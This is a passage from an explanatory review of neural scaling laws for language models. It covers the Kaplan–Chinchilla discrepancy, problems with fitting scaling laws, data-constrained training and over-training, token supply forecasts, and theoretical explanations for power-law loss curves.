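The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models needed for their whole training. These models had to be trained on extra text to get past it, so the best number of tokens looked too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow very slowly as the budget increased.

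Batch size caused a similar problem. Each step used about 524,000 tokens, so at small budgets the best models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few.

All three problems affect small models more than large ones. Errors at one end of a line change its slope, and Kaplan's team extended that line to much larger budgets.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by calculation. The 2020 study left embeddings out of its parameter counts, though they can be half the total in a model with about 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embeddings from the count, and simulated models of the sizes in the 2020 study. The parameter exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and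 measured an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

The two explanations overlap, since the last layer and the embeddings are the same size and models often share one table between them. The account by Porian and colleagues is more complete, because it also reproduces the higher exponent that Kaplan's team measured before any correction, and its experiments used about a thousand times as much compute. Those experiments were still smaller than the Chinchilla runs. Porian's team also tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, but they checked and concluded that any effect was small.

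In both studies, lowering the learning rate during training made little difference to the best split. It did reduce the loss, by more in larger runs, so it is still worth doing. Porian and colleagues add that the 2020 experiments on images, video and mathematics had the same last-layer and warm-up problems, which helps explain why their results agreed so closely with the 2020 rule for text.

### How far to trust a fitted law

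Since 2022, researchers have found many other ways to get a scaling law slightly wrong. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published laws and found that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the fitting method, and that each choice can change the conclusion, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) uses a toy simulation to illustrate how tricky the fitting is in practice.

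Training every test model at the same ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, leaves the exponents poorly determined, though it may seem efficient to a researcher who already favors that ratio. If D is always 20N, the data term B/Dᵝ is just another power of N, so the fitted loss is a sum of two similar falling curves. The fit can move loss from one term to the other with hardly any change in the total. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses this problem and recommends varying the ratio. Changing only the model size does not solve it.

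Even with good coverage, the fit remains somewhat ambiguous. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects this problem to the Rashomon effect in statistics, in which quite different models explain the same data about equally well. A wide range of constants fits the small runs, but their forecasts diverge at larger scales, as those from the published and refitted Chinchilla constants do.

The method of equal-cost runs can also put the lowest point in the wrong place, even with noise-free data, because it fits a parabola to a valley that is not exactly parabolic. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, estimated the effect of this bias from the measurements that Meta published for its Llama 3 models. They calculate that it would lead a developer to choose too few parameters, and that on a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP the mistake would waste the equivalent of 6.5 percent of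 the compute, or about $1.4 million. That cost is small for a run of that size because the bottom of the valley is flat.

The Chinchilla formula may also be too simple. Because it adds the parameter and data terms separately, extra data reduces a small model's loss by the same amount as a large model's. In Kaplan's joint formula, model size and data interact, and *Skaling* (2026) restores that interaction while keeping Chinchilla's exponents. On one large set of runs, the new law's prediction error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's for larger models and less than half for longer training. The two were nearly equal on the most distant forecasts, but when they were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's most distant forecasts were six times worse.

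The advice about splitting compute has held up better than the constants behind it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results under various disturbances and confirmed the advice. However, Porian and colleagues note that DeepSeek measured a parameter exponent of 0.58 on one dataset, and that the developers of MiniCPM found their small model did best with more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla. Teams disagree about whether such differences come from the data, the model design or the experiments. A developer who trains on 20 tokens per parameter is therefore unlikely to be far from the best loss for a given budget, but using the formula behind that ratio to forecast the loss of a run hundreds of times larger is much riskier.

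Researchers still disagree about whether small models are enough for this work. Li and colleagues judged that laws are unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues attribute such failures to poor tuning. They tested the forecasts from their own small models on one with 268 million parameters. The way they counted parameters made little difference to how well the law fitted. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98 percent, and choosing the settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved it.

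These results are compatible with those of Porian and colleagues, who found that lowering the rate hardly changes the best split. Lourie and colleagues were predicting the loss itself, which is a harder test.

Lourie and colleagues also found that larger models are easier to tune. The share of random combinations of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, so the team suggests searching thoroughly at that scale and carrying the settings up to larger models with simple rules. They used this approach to study where a Transformer should rescale its internal numbers, a question that had once taken the field years to settle. They found that rescaling before each layer's main computation works better as models grow.

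## What changes when data is scarce or the model must be cheap to run?

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter assumes that a developer has enough fresh text for its budget and that training is the only cost. Often neither is true, because text runs short early in small languages and specialised subjects, and a popular model costs money every time someone uses it. Developers who run short of text train on the same text more than once. To reduce running costs, they use *over-training*, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Over-training uses up text faster, which makes a shortage worse.

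### Repeating the same text

An *epoch* is one full pass through the training text. Most early language models were trained for a single epoch. To find out what further epochs are worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the *effective data*:

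D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the runs. The formula comes from assuming that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. The total is then the geometric series U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …, in which the repeats together can never add more than R* × U, where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, the sum is very close to the formula above. The best fit was R* = 15.4, so each epoch is worth about 6 percent less than the last.

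For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Value of the last epoch compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 85% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 39% |
| 64 | 6.4 trillion | 1.61 trillion | 2% |

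However long a model trains on repeated data, the result is never better than 1.64 trillion fresh tokens would give. The first few repeats are almost as good as fresh data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also held up until about four epochs.

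Computer code can also supplement scarce text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with Python code without lowering the average score on those language tasks. They suggest that doubling the data with code and then training for four epochs would work about as well as having eight times as much text.

### More epochs or a larger model?

In the effective-data formula, extra epochs can become worthless but never harmful. In real training they can do harm, because a model that rereads a small collection too often overfits. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

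L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U × (1 + R))ᵝ + P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a large model overfits sooner than a small one. In their most detailed version, each further epoch does more damage than the one before.

Muennighoff's team recommended spending extra compute mainly on more epochs, while Lovelace's team found that beyond some point a larger model trained for fewer epochs does better. Lovelace's team tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, training the model that each team's scaling law recommended for those amounts.

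| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

They traced the disagreement to A, B and the other Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's runs instead of fitting their own. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among the team's single-epoch models. Refitted constants explained 99 percent, and the two analyses agree when these are used.

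Overfitting also depends on *weight decay*, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times its usual value, which cut the penalty by about 70 percent. The higher value also made models slightly worse on fresh text, so it helps only when a developer repeats data heavily. They derived their law from models with at most a billion parameters, trained for at most 16 epochs, and nobody has shown that it holds for the largest models.

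*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) derives a split that matches Chinchilla's when data is free and moves towards less text and more epochs as data gets more expensive.

### How much text is left?

Forecasts of when developers will run out of text have mostly moved later. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

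Two later findings undermined that estimate. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections, which multiplied the supply by about five, and the results on repetition multiplied it by another two to five. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure allows for repetition, so it is larger than the amount of distinct text. The paper projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. With compute-optimal training, the date would be about 2028, but over-training by a factor of five would bring it forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

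Others have given earlier dates for running out of data. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, a Stanford report said in April 2024 that companies could run out within months, when Epoch was already preparing to push its own date later. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes more recent claims by Elon Musk that AI had exhausted all human data and by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the world had reached "peak data".

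Epoch's 2024 range has held up better, as far as outsiders can tell. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If so, the largest developers may be close to the central estimate. The exact size of the stock has only a modest effect on when it runs out. Epoch's director told Semafor that the internet grows by about 7 percent a year while training datasets grow by 200 percent, or triple. At that rate, a stock ten times larger would last only about two more years.

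A developer that has run out of text can still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could provide the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. Extra parameters can replace only a limited amount of data. At the compute-optimal split, the loss from too few parameters about equals the loss from too few tokens. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter loss, so the token loss could roughly double without raising the total. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, such a model would need about one-seventh as much data. Patel uses the published constants and gets about one-tenth.

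### Counting the cost of use

The Chinchilla calculation minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) instead fix a target loss and minimise the total compute for training and use. Each token takes about 6 operations per parameter in training and about 2 when the model processes it for a user. The total is therefore about 6ND + 2NT, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and T is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime.

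For example, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens, the split that Chinchilla's constants recommend, should reach the same loss as a model with 16.4 billion parameters trained on 3.27 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes more compute (3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 2.8 × 10²³), but it uses 45 percent less compute for each token it processes for a user.

| Tokens processed for users | Total for the larger model (10²³ FLOP) | Total for the smaller model (10²³ FLOP) | Cheaper choice |
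|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.9 | 3.3 | Larger, by 12% |
| 5 trillion | 5.8 | 4.9 | Smaller, by 16% |
| 50 trillion | 32.8 | 19.6 | Smaller, by 40% |

The two cost the same at about 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of text used to train the larger model.

These figures depend on the published Chinchilla constants, which exaggerate the benefit of extra tokens at this scale. With the refitted constants, the smaller model would need about 5.2 trillion training tokens to match the larger one, and it would not become cheaper until it had processed about 8 trillion tokens of user input and model output. Over-training is still worthwhile for a heavily used model, but the model must be used more than the published constants imply.

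The argument for smaller models is stronger in dollars than in FLOP, because chips generate text inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assume that a chip reaches 50 percent of its top speed in training but only 1 percent when generating text. At 2023 prices and 17.5 billion requests (about 5 trillion tokens), they estimate that the cheapest model with the same loss as the 30-billion-parameter model would have 8.6 billion parameters and cost $4.5 million to train and run, compared with $10.8 million for the larger model.

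They also tested whether small models keep improving by training 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the savings from extreme over-training are probably smaller than such formulas suggest.

### How over-trained are the largest models?

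The degree of over-training is easy to estimate for open-weight models. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is more than 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained at about 10 times that ratio. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses 600 tokens per parameter in one of its projections because that is the ratio for DeepSeek V4, 30 times the compute-optimal ratio.

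The figure of 100 times for leading closed models has much weaker support. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to design AI chips at Google, worked it out on a blackboard in an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He assumed that total cost is lowest when a company spends about equally on pretraining, RL and use, which implies that a model should read about as many tokens in pretraining as it later processes for users. He guessed that a leading model processes 50 million tokens per second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens, so its pretraining data would be about that large too. If about 100 billion parameters are active for each token, that is 100 times the compute-optimal amount of 2 trillion tokens.

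Pope said that this involved guesswork. Patel, the host, added that someone had told him the training text for a leading model came to 150 trillion tokens, but admitted that the figure was poorly sourced. (Patel discloses on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he is an investor in MatX.) Villalobos and colleagues calculated in 2024 that over-training by up to 100 times could maximise a developer's profit, but their calculation doesn't show how much companies actually over-train.

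How over-trained a model is also depends on which parameters we count, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a model with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active at a time, that was trained on 2.28 trillion tokens in its first stage. It was over-trained by a factor of 57 if we count only the active parameters, or about 6 if we count all of them.

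### Better data or better models?

Much of the progress in pretraining has come from choosing better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model (from GPT-2 to OLMo 2) and one public dataset (from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb), then trained combinations from different years with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

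Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the models learned from different text and comparing their losses would not have been fair. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data improvements were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, so a developer using the 2025 data could match the 2019 data's score with a twelfth of the compute. The model improvements were equivalent to 3.7 times as much compute. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

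These models were small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP trains about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even the oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens, so extra text would have helped little, and most of the gain probably came from better text selection.

Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models:

- Many model improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible at all, for example by keeping training stable or saving memory. An experiment with small models misses most of that benefit.
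- A small model has little room and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may be able to learn from almost anything.
- Over-trained models need so much text that a strict filter would leave them repeating it for dozens of epochs.

Mohri and colleagues tested the second of these ideas. They compared training on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with training on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2 percent of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on filtered text. With 330 million parameters or more, and enough passes through the data, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss. Adding web pages with their words in random order also helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens.

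However, unfiltered text needs an enormous amount of compute to outperform filtered text. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on one widely used filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, so filtering still improves results at current scales.

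When high-quality text is scarce, developers have to choose between repeating it and adding text of lower quality, and the evidence is mixed. *Loop the Loopies!* reports training for four epochs on 570 billion high-quality tokens, because earlier experience suggested this can work better than one pass over a larger, worse collection. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeating a small, information-rich collection of German text worked better than training on fresh random text, and that the advantage lasted well beyond four epochs. But in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which used models with 100 million parameters, loosening the quality filter worked better than repeating only the best text. That text had only 26 million tokens, about 20,000 times fewer than the Loopies collection, which may explain the difference.

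### Synthetic data

The obvious way to get more training data is to have AI models write it, and Patel and Han say that the leading laboratories use such synthetic data widely. They consider it crucial for future progress whether synthetic data can expand a dataset without making the model worse, but they did not test this. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can discard the wrong ones. Patel regards reinforcement learning as a form of synthetic data generation, since the model produces many attempts and learns from those that pass a check.

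Synthetic text is already a regular part of published training recipes. After four epochs on web pages, the larger Loopie model trained on a mixture of about 1.26 trillion tokens, including 222 billion tokens of synthetic web text as well as synthetic reasoning examples. Nobody has published a scaling law that converts synthetic tokens into an equivalent number of fresh human ones, as Muennighoff's formula does for repeated text. Mohri and colleagues think the value of synthetic data depends on why low-quality web text helps large models. If that text contains useful information, synthetic data would only raise the amount of compute at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice. If it mainly helps by preventing overfitting, synthetic data might be better at any scale.

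## Why does loss follow a power law?

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams measured their scaling laws but did not explain them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the causes as "poorly understood". A developer who knew the cause could judge whether loss will keep falling at the same rate in training runs far larger than any so far, and whether anything can make it fall faster. Most theories trace the power law to the structure of the training data, while a newer one traces it to the design of the network. The theories disagree about whether better data can change the exponent.

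### Points on a smooth surface

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation in 2020. A 32 × 32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, but nearly all combinations of values look like static. Real images fill only a small part of that space, which Sharma and Kaplan model as a curved surface, or *manifold*, with a much smaller number of dimensions, d.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument from model size to data. They assume that a model fits its training points and interpolates between them, so its error on a new example depends on the distance to the nearest training point. Halving the spacing between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2ᵈ times as many on a d-dimensional surface. If the model in effect draws straight lines between points, its error grows with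 the square of the spacing. The loss grows with the square of the error, and so with the fourth power of the spacing. So 2ᵈ times as much data cuts the loss to a sixteenth, a power law with exponent 4/d. Halving the loss takes about 6 times as much data in 10 dimensions, where the exponent is 0.4, and about 1,000 times as much in 40 dimensions, where it is 0.1.

To test this, Bahri and colleagues used one network to label artificial inputs with a known number of dimensions, then trained other networks on those labels. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on real image collections, where the dimension has to be estimated. Merging the 100 categories of one collection into broader groups left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images of another changed it strongly. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

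The theory also has a regime with an exponent of exactly 1. If a developer keeps adding data to a model of fixed size, the loss approaches the best that the model can do, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues call this *variance-limited* scaling, and the geometric kind *resolution-limited*. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) corrects this slightly. In the linear models it analyses, the two kinds of scaling occur together, and the scarce resource always has the resolution-limited exponent while the plentiful one has the variance-limited exponent.

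Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the dimension from a measured exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of 0.54 for a chemistry model, which implies a surface of at least about 7.4 dimensions. For text, the estimate depends on the fit. Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 implies about 42 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 implies about 11. The estimates differ largely because only the Chinchilla formula includes an irreducible loss. Without a separate measurement of the dimension of text, the theory can fit almost any exponent.

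### Skills learned in order of use

In a second explanation, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that predicting text takes many separate skills, called *quanta*, each a fact or procedure that a model either has or lacks. A well-trained model learns the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law.

Suppose, for example, that every token requires exactly one skill, and that a model's loss above the floor is 1 on tokens whose skill it lacks and 0 on the others. Its average loss above the floor is then the share of tokens whose skill it lacks. Suppose also that the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². The shares must add up to 100 percent, so 61 percent of tokens need the most common skill, 15 percent the second and 7 percent the third. A model with the first 10 skills lacks the skill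 needed for 5.8 percent of tokens, and a model with the first 100 lacks it for 0.6 percent. Loss above the floor therefore falls about tenfold when the number of skills grows tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 1.

In general, if skill frequencies fall as 1/k^(1+α), the loss that remains after a model learns n skills falls roughly as 1/n^α. The last column of the table uses α = 0.083, the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia family of open language models.

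| Skills the model has | Loss left if frequencies fall as 1/k² | Loss left if frequencies fall as 1/k¹·⁰⁸³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.785 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.651 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.538 |
| 10,000 | 0.000061 | 0.444 |

With α = 0.083, each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned removes only about 17 percent of the remaining loss, because rare skills together account for so much of the text.

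If every skill uses the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times the skills, and the parameter exponent is α. Loss falls more slowly with data, because a model must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it. When frequencies fall as 1/k², the tenth skill is 100 times rarer than the first, so 100 times the data brings only ten times the skills. In general, the data exponent is α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

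Measurements on language models show the opposite. The data exponent was slightly larger than the parameter exponent both in Kaplan's fits (0.095 against 0.076) and in the refitted Chinchilla formula (0.366 against 0.348). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a variant, suited to modern training algorithms, in which the two exponents are equal.

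Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 included an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters each prediction depended on. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, against an expected −1.083, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The two slopes agree within that uncertainty, but the uncertainty is larger than the measured scaling exponent,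 and a slope of −1.24 corresponds to an exponent of 0.24, about three times the measured one.

Michaud and colleagues think the riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, because the loss on most tokens improves gradually over several model sizes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) relaxes this assumption by describing a network that learns many skills gradually and in parallel. It also derives power-law skill frequencies from a model of how data points cluster, instead of assuming them.

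### Models simple enough to solve

Another approach is to study a simplified network whose loss researchers can calculate exactly. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) uses a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer.

Maloney and colleagues describe a dataset by how much it varies along each of its independent directions, ranked from most variation to least. In a standard set of small photographs and in Wikipedia text, the variation falls as a power law from about the tenth direction onwards. A model learns the directions with the most variation first, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain with a worked example of linear regression in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. The number of directions it can learn is limited by the number of its parameters or training examples, whichever is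 smaller. The remaining loss comes from the directions it has not learned, and adding these up gives a power law, by the same calculation as for skills. Maloney and colleagues summarise the result as "power-law in, power-law out". Purely random data lacks this structure and gives no scaling law.

The geometric theory fits this picture, since Bahri and colleagues argue that smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface generally produce a power law in the variation. The variation along the i-th direction falls as 1/i^(1 + α), where α is proportional to 1/d and is also the exponent of the loss.

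The solvable model also predicts that parameters and examples should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann's team found for language models. It predicts that the power law will end, with the loss levelling off, once the number of parameters or examples exceeds the number of independent directions in the source of the data. Experiments on language models had not shown this by 2022, and Maloney and colleagues did not know how many independent directions text has.

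A network with a fixed first layer leaves out much of what real networks do. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* adds training time and predicts different exponents for time and model size. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let the network learn its own features. This can improve the exponents only on harder tasks, because they stay the same for tasks that an untrained network's features can already represent.

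### Beating the power law with better data

If the exponent comes from the data, a developer should be able to change it by choosing data differently. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) changed it this way for image classifiers, which is good evidence that the exponent is not fixed.

"Beyond neural scaling laws" argues that most randomly chosen examples repeat what the model already knows. It ranks examples by difficulty and discards the easy ones. In a simple classifier that can be analysed mathematically, error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples when they are chosen at random. Always keeping the same fraction of the hardest examples helps at first, but the same power law then returns. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the collection grows, error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. When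 there is little data, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the model has not yet learned the basics.

On three standard image collections, error did fall faster than a power law, but the gain depends on how well the examples are ranked. In the simple classifier, ranking quality can be measured by the angle between the ranking program's decision boundary and the true one. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large collection brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. Below these limits, error follows a power law again. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even when just a fifth of the images were discarded, only a few methods matched training on the full set.

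*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, argues that methods that score examples one by one generally cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, where the largest gains would have to come from. The faster curve also counts only the examples kept. A developer must still collect the larger set, so pruning reduces training compute but not the amount of text needed. Sorscher's team also did not test it on language models.

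### Is the power law an artefact of fitting?

Most researchers assume a power law before they fit anything. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 studies and found that 45 used one. According to *Ambiguous Fits*, researchers usually pick a family of formulas first and use the data only to set the constants. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out other formulas that would fit as well.

Over a narrow range, a power law with a small exponent is also hard to tell apart from other slowly falling curves. For example, suppose the exponent is 0.095 and the data grows a hundredfold. After the first tenfold increase, the power law has fallen to 0.80 of its starting value, and a logarithmic curve through the same endpoints has fallen to 0.82. An experiment would have to measure the loss to within about 2 percent to distinguish them.

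Other formulas do fit better in some cases:

- *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four formulas using a statistic that penalises extra constants. The best one for data has an exponent that changes at a certain point, and the best one for model size levels off.
- Many real curves start out flat and only later follow a power law, a bend that the usual formulas cannot reproduce, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025).
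- In a study of models that store their parameters with fewer digits, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), several formulas were reasonable fits. It notes that researchers in this position often choose the one that is easiest to interpret.

There is good evidence for the power law as an approximation, though not as an exact law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares power laws with exponential curves. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when the amount of data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when model size varied. This is a weak test, because an exponential flattens much sooner. Kaplan's team tried closer alternatives, including a logarithm, over eight orders of magnitude of compute. With the compute exponent of 0.050, a power law and a logarithmic curve that match at both ends of that range would differ by about 11 percent at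 its midpoint, which is easy to see. GPT-3's loss later fell close to a line fitted to much smaller models, which would be unlikely if the formula had fit the earlier points only by chance.

Maloney and colleagues point out that the data does not have to follow an exact power law, because an approximate one produces the same kind of loss curve. The claims that a single exponent holds at every scale, or that the two-variable Chinchilla formula is correct, are less well supported. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* recommends dropping that formula, because it lacks a strong theoretical basis, and estimating the loss with a small neural network instead.

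### Can a theory predict an exponent?

Most of these theories need a measured exponent, or an estimate of some property of the data, to predict a number. Liu and Gore (2026) use neither in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and design change only the constant factors.

In their account, the loss above the floor has three parts:

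- Training is incomplete. The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities produces smaller and smaller corrections as predictions become more confident, so this part falls with training time to the power 1/3. Since training time is roughly proportional to the number of fresh tokens, the data exponent is also 1/3.
- The network is too narrow. It stores more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, and the resulting interference falls in proportion to 1/width.
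- The network is too shallow. Its layers average out one another's errors, so this part falls in proportion to 1/depth.

The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth. Doubling both width and depth therefore takes eight times the parameters and halves the last two parts, which gives an exponent of 1/3. If added compute increases parameters and data by the same factor, the exponent for compute is 1/6, so halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times the compute.

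The refitted Chinchilla constants can be compared with the other theories, which need the parameter exponent as an input. Those theories' formulas then give the data and compute figures.

| | Parameters | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |
| Michaud and colleagues | 0.348 (input) | 0.258 | 0.148 |
| Bahri and colleagues | 0.348 (input) | 0.348 | 0.174 |
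| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The first two measured exponents have standard errors of about 0.02, so Liu and Gore's figures are close, and the skills model's data exponent is clearly too low. But the Chinchilla measurements were public years before Liu and Gore wrote, so their explanation came after the fact.

Results from particle physics are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that fitted the Chinchilla formula to models that classify sprays of particles. One found exponents of 0.44 for parameters and 0.22 for data, and the other found 0.68 and 0.07. Uslu and colleagues trained some models only on the classification task and pretrained others on simulated collisions. Without pretraining, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.52.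 With pretraining on the most varied simulations, the exponent was 0.22, whereas Liu and Gore's theory would give 0.5. These models sort particle data into ten classes and do not predict text, so Liu and Gore's theory may still hold for language models.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real prediction of the data exponent. The derivation starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The link between two words weakens in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the distance between them. With D training tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n^γ, so the data exponent is γ/(2β). For example, if γ were 0.3 and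 β were 1, the exponent would be 0.15.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities for a set of short stories written by AI models and a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained networks of two designs on each set, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. The formula has no constants to adjust, but the prediction still relies on trained models as well as the text. Counting word sequences directly is impractical, so the team estimated γ (0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia) from the losses of models it had already trained. The theory covers only cases where data, rather than model size or compute, is the limit.

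## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

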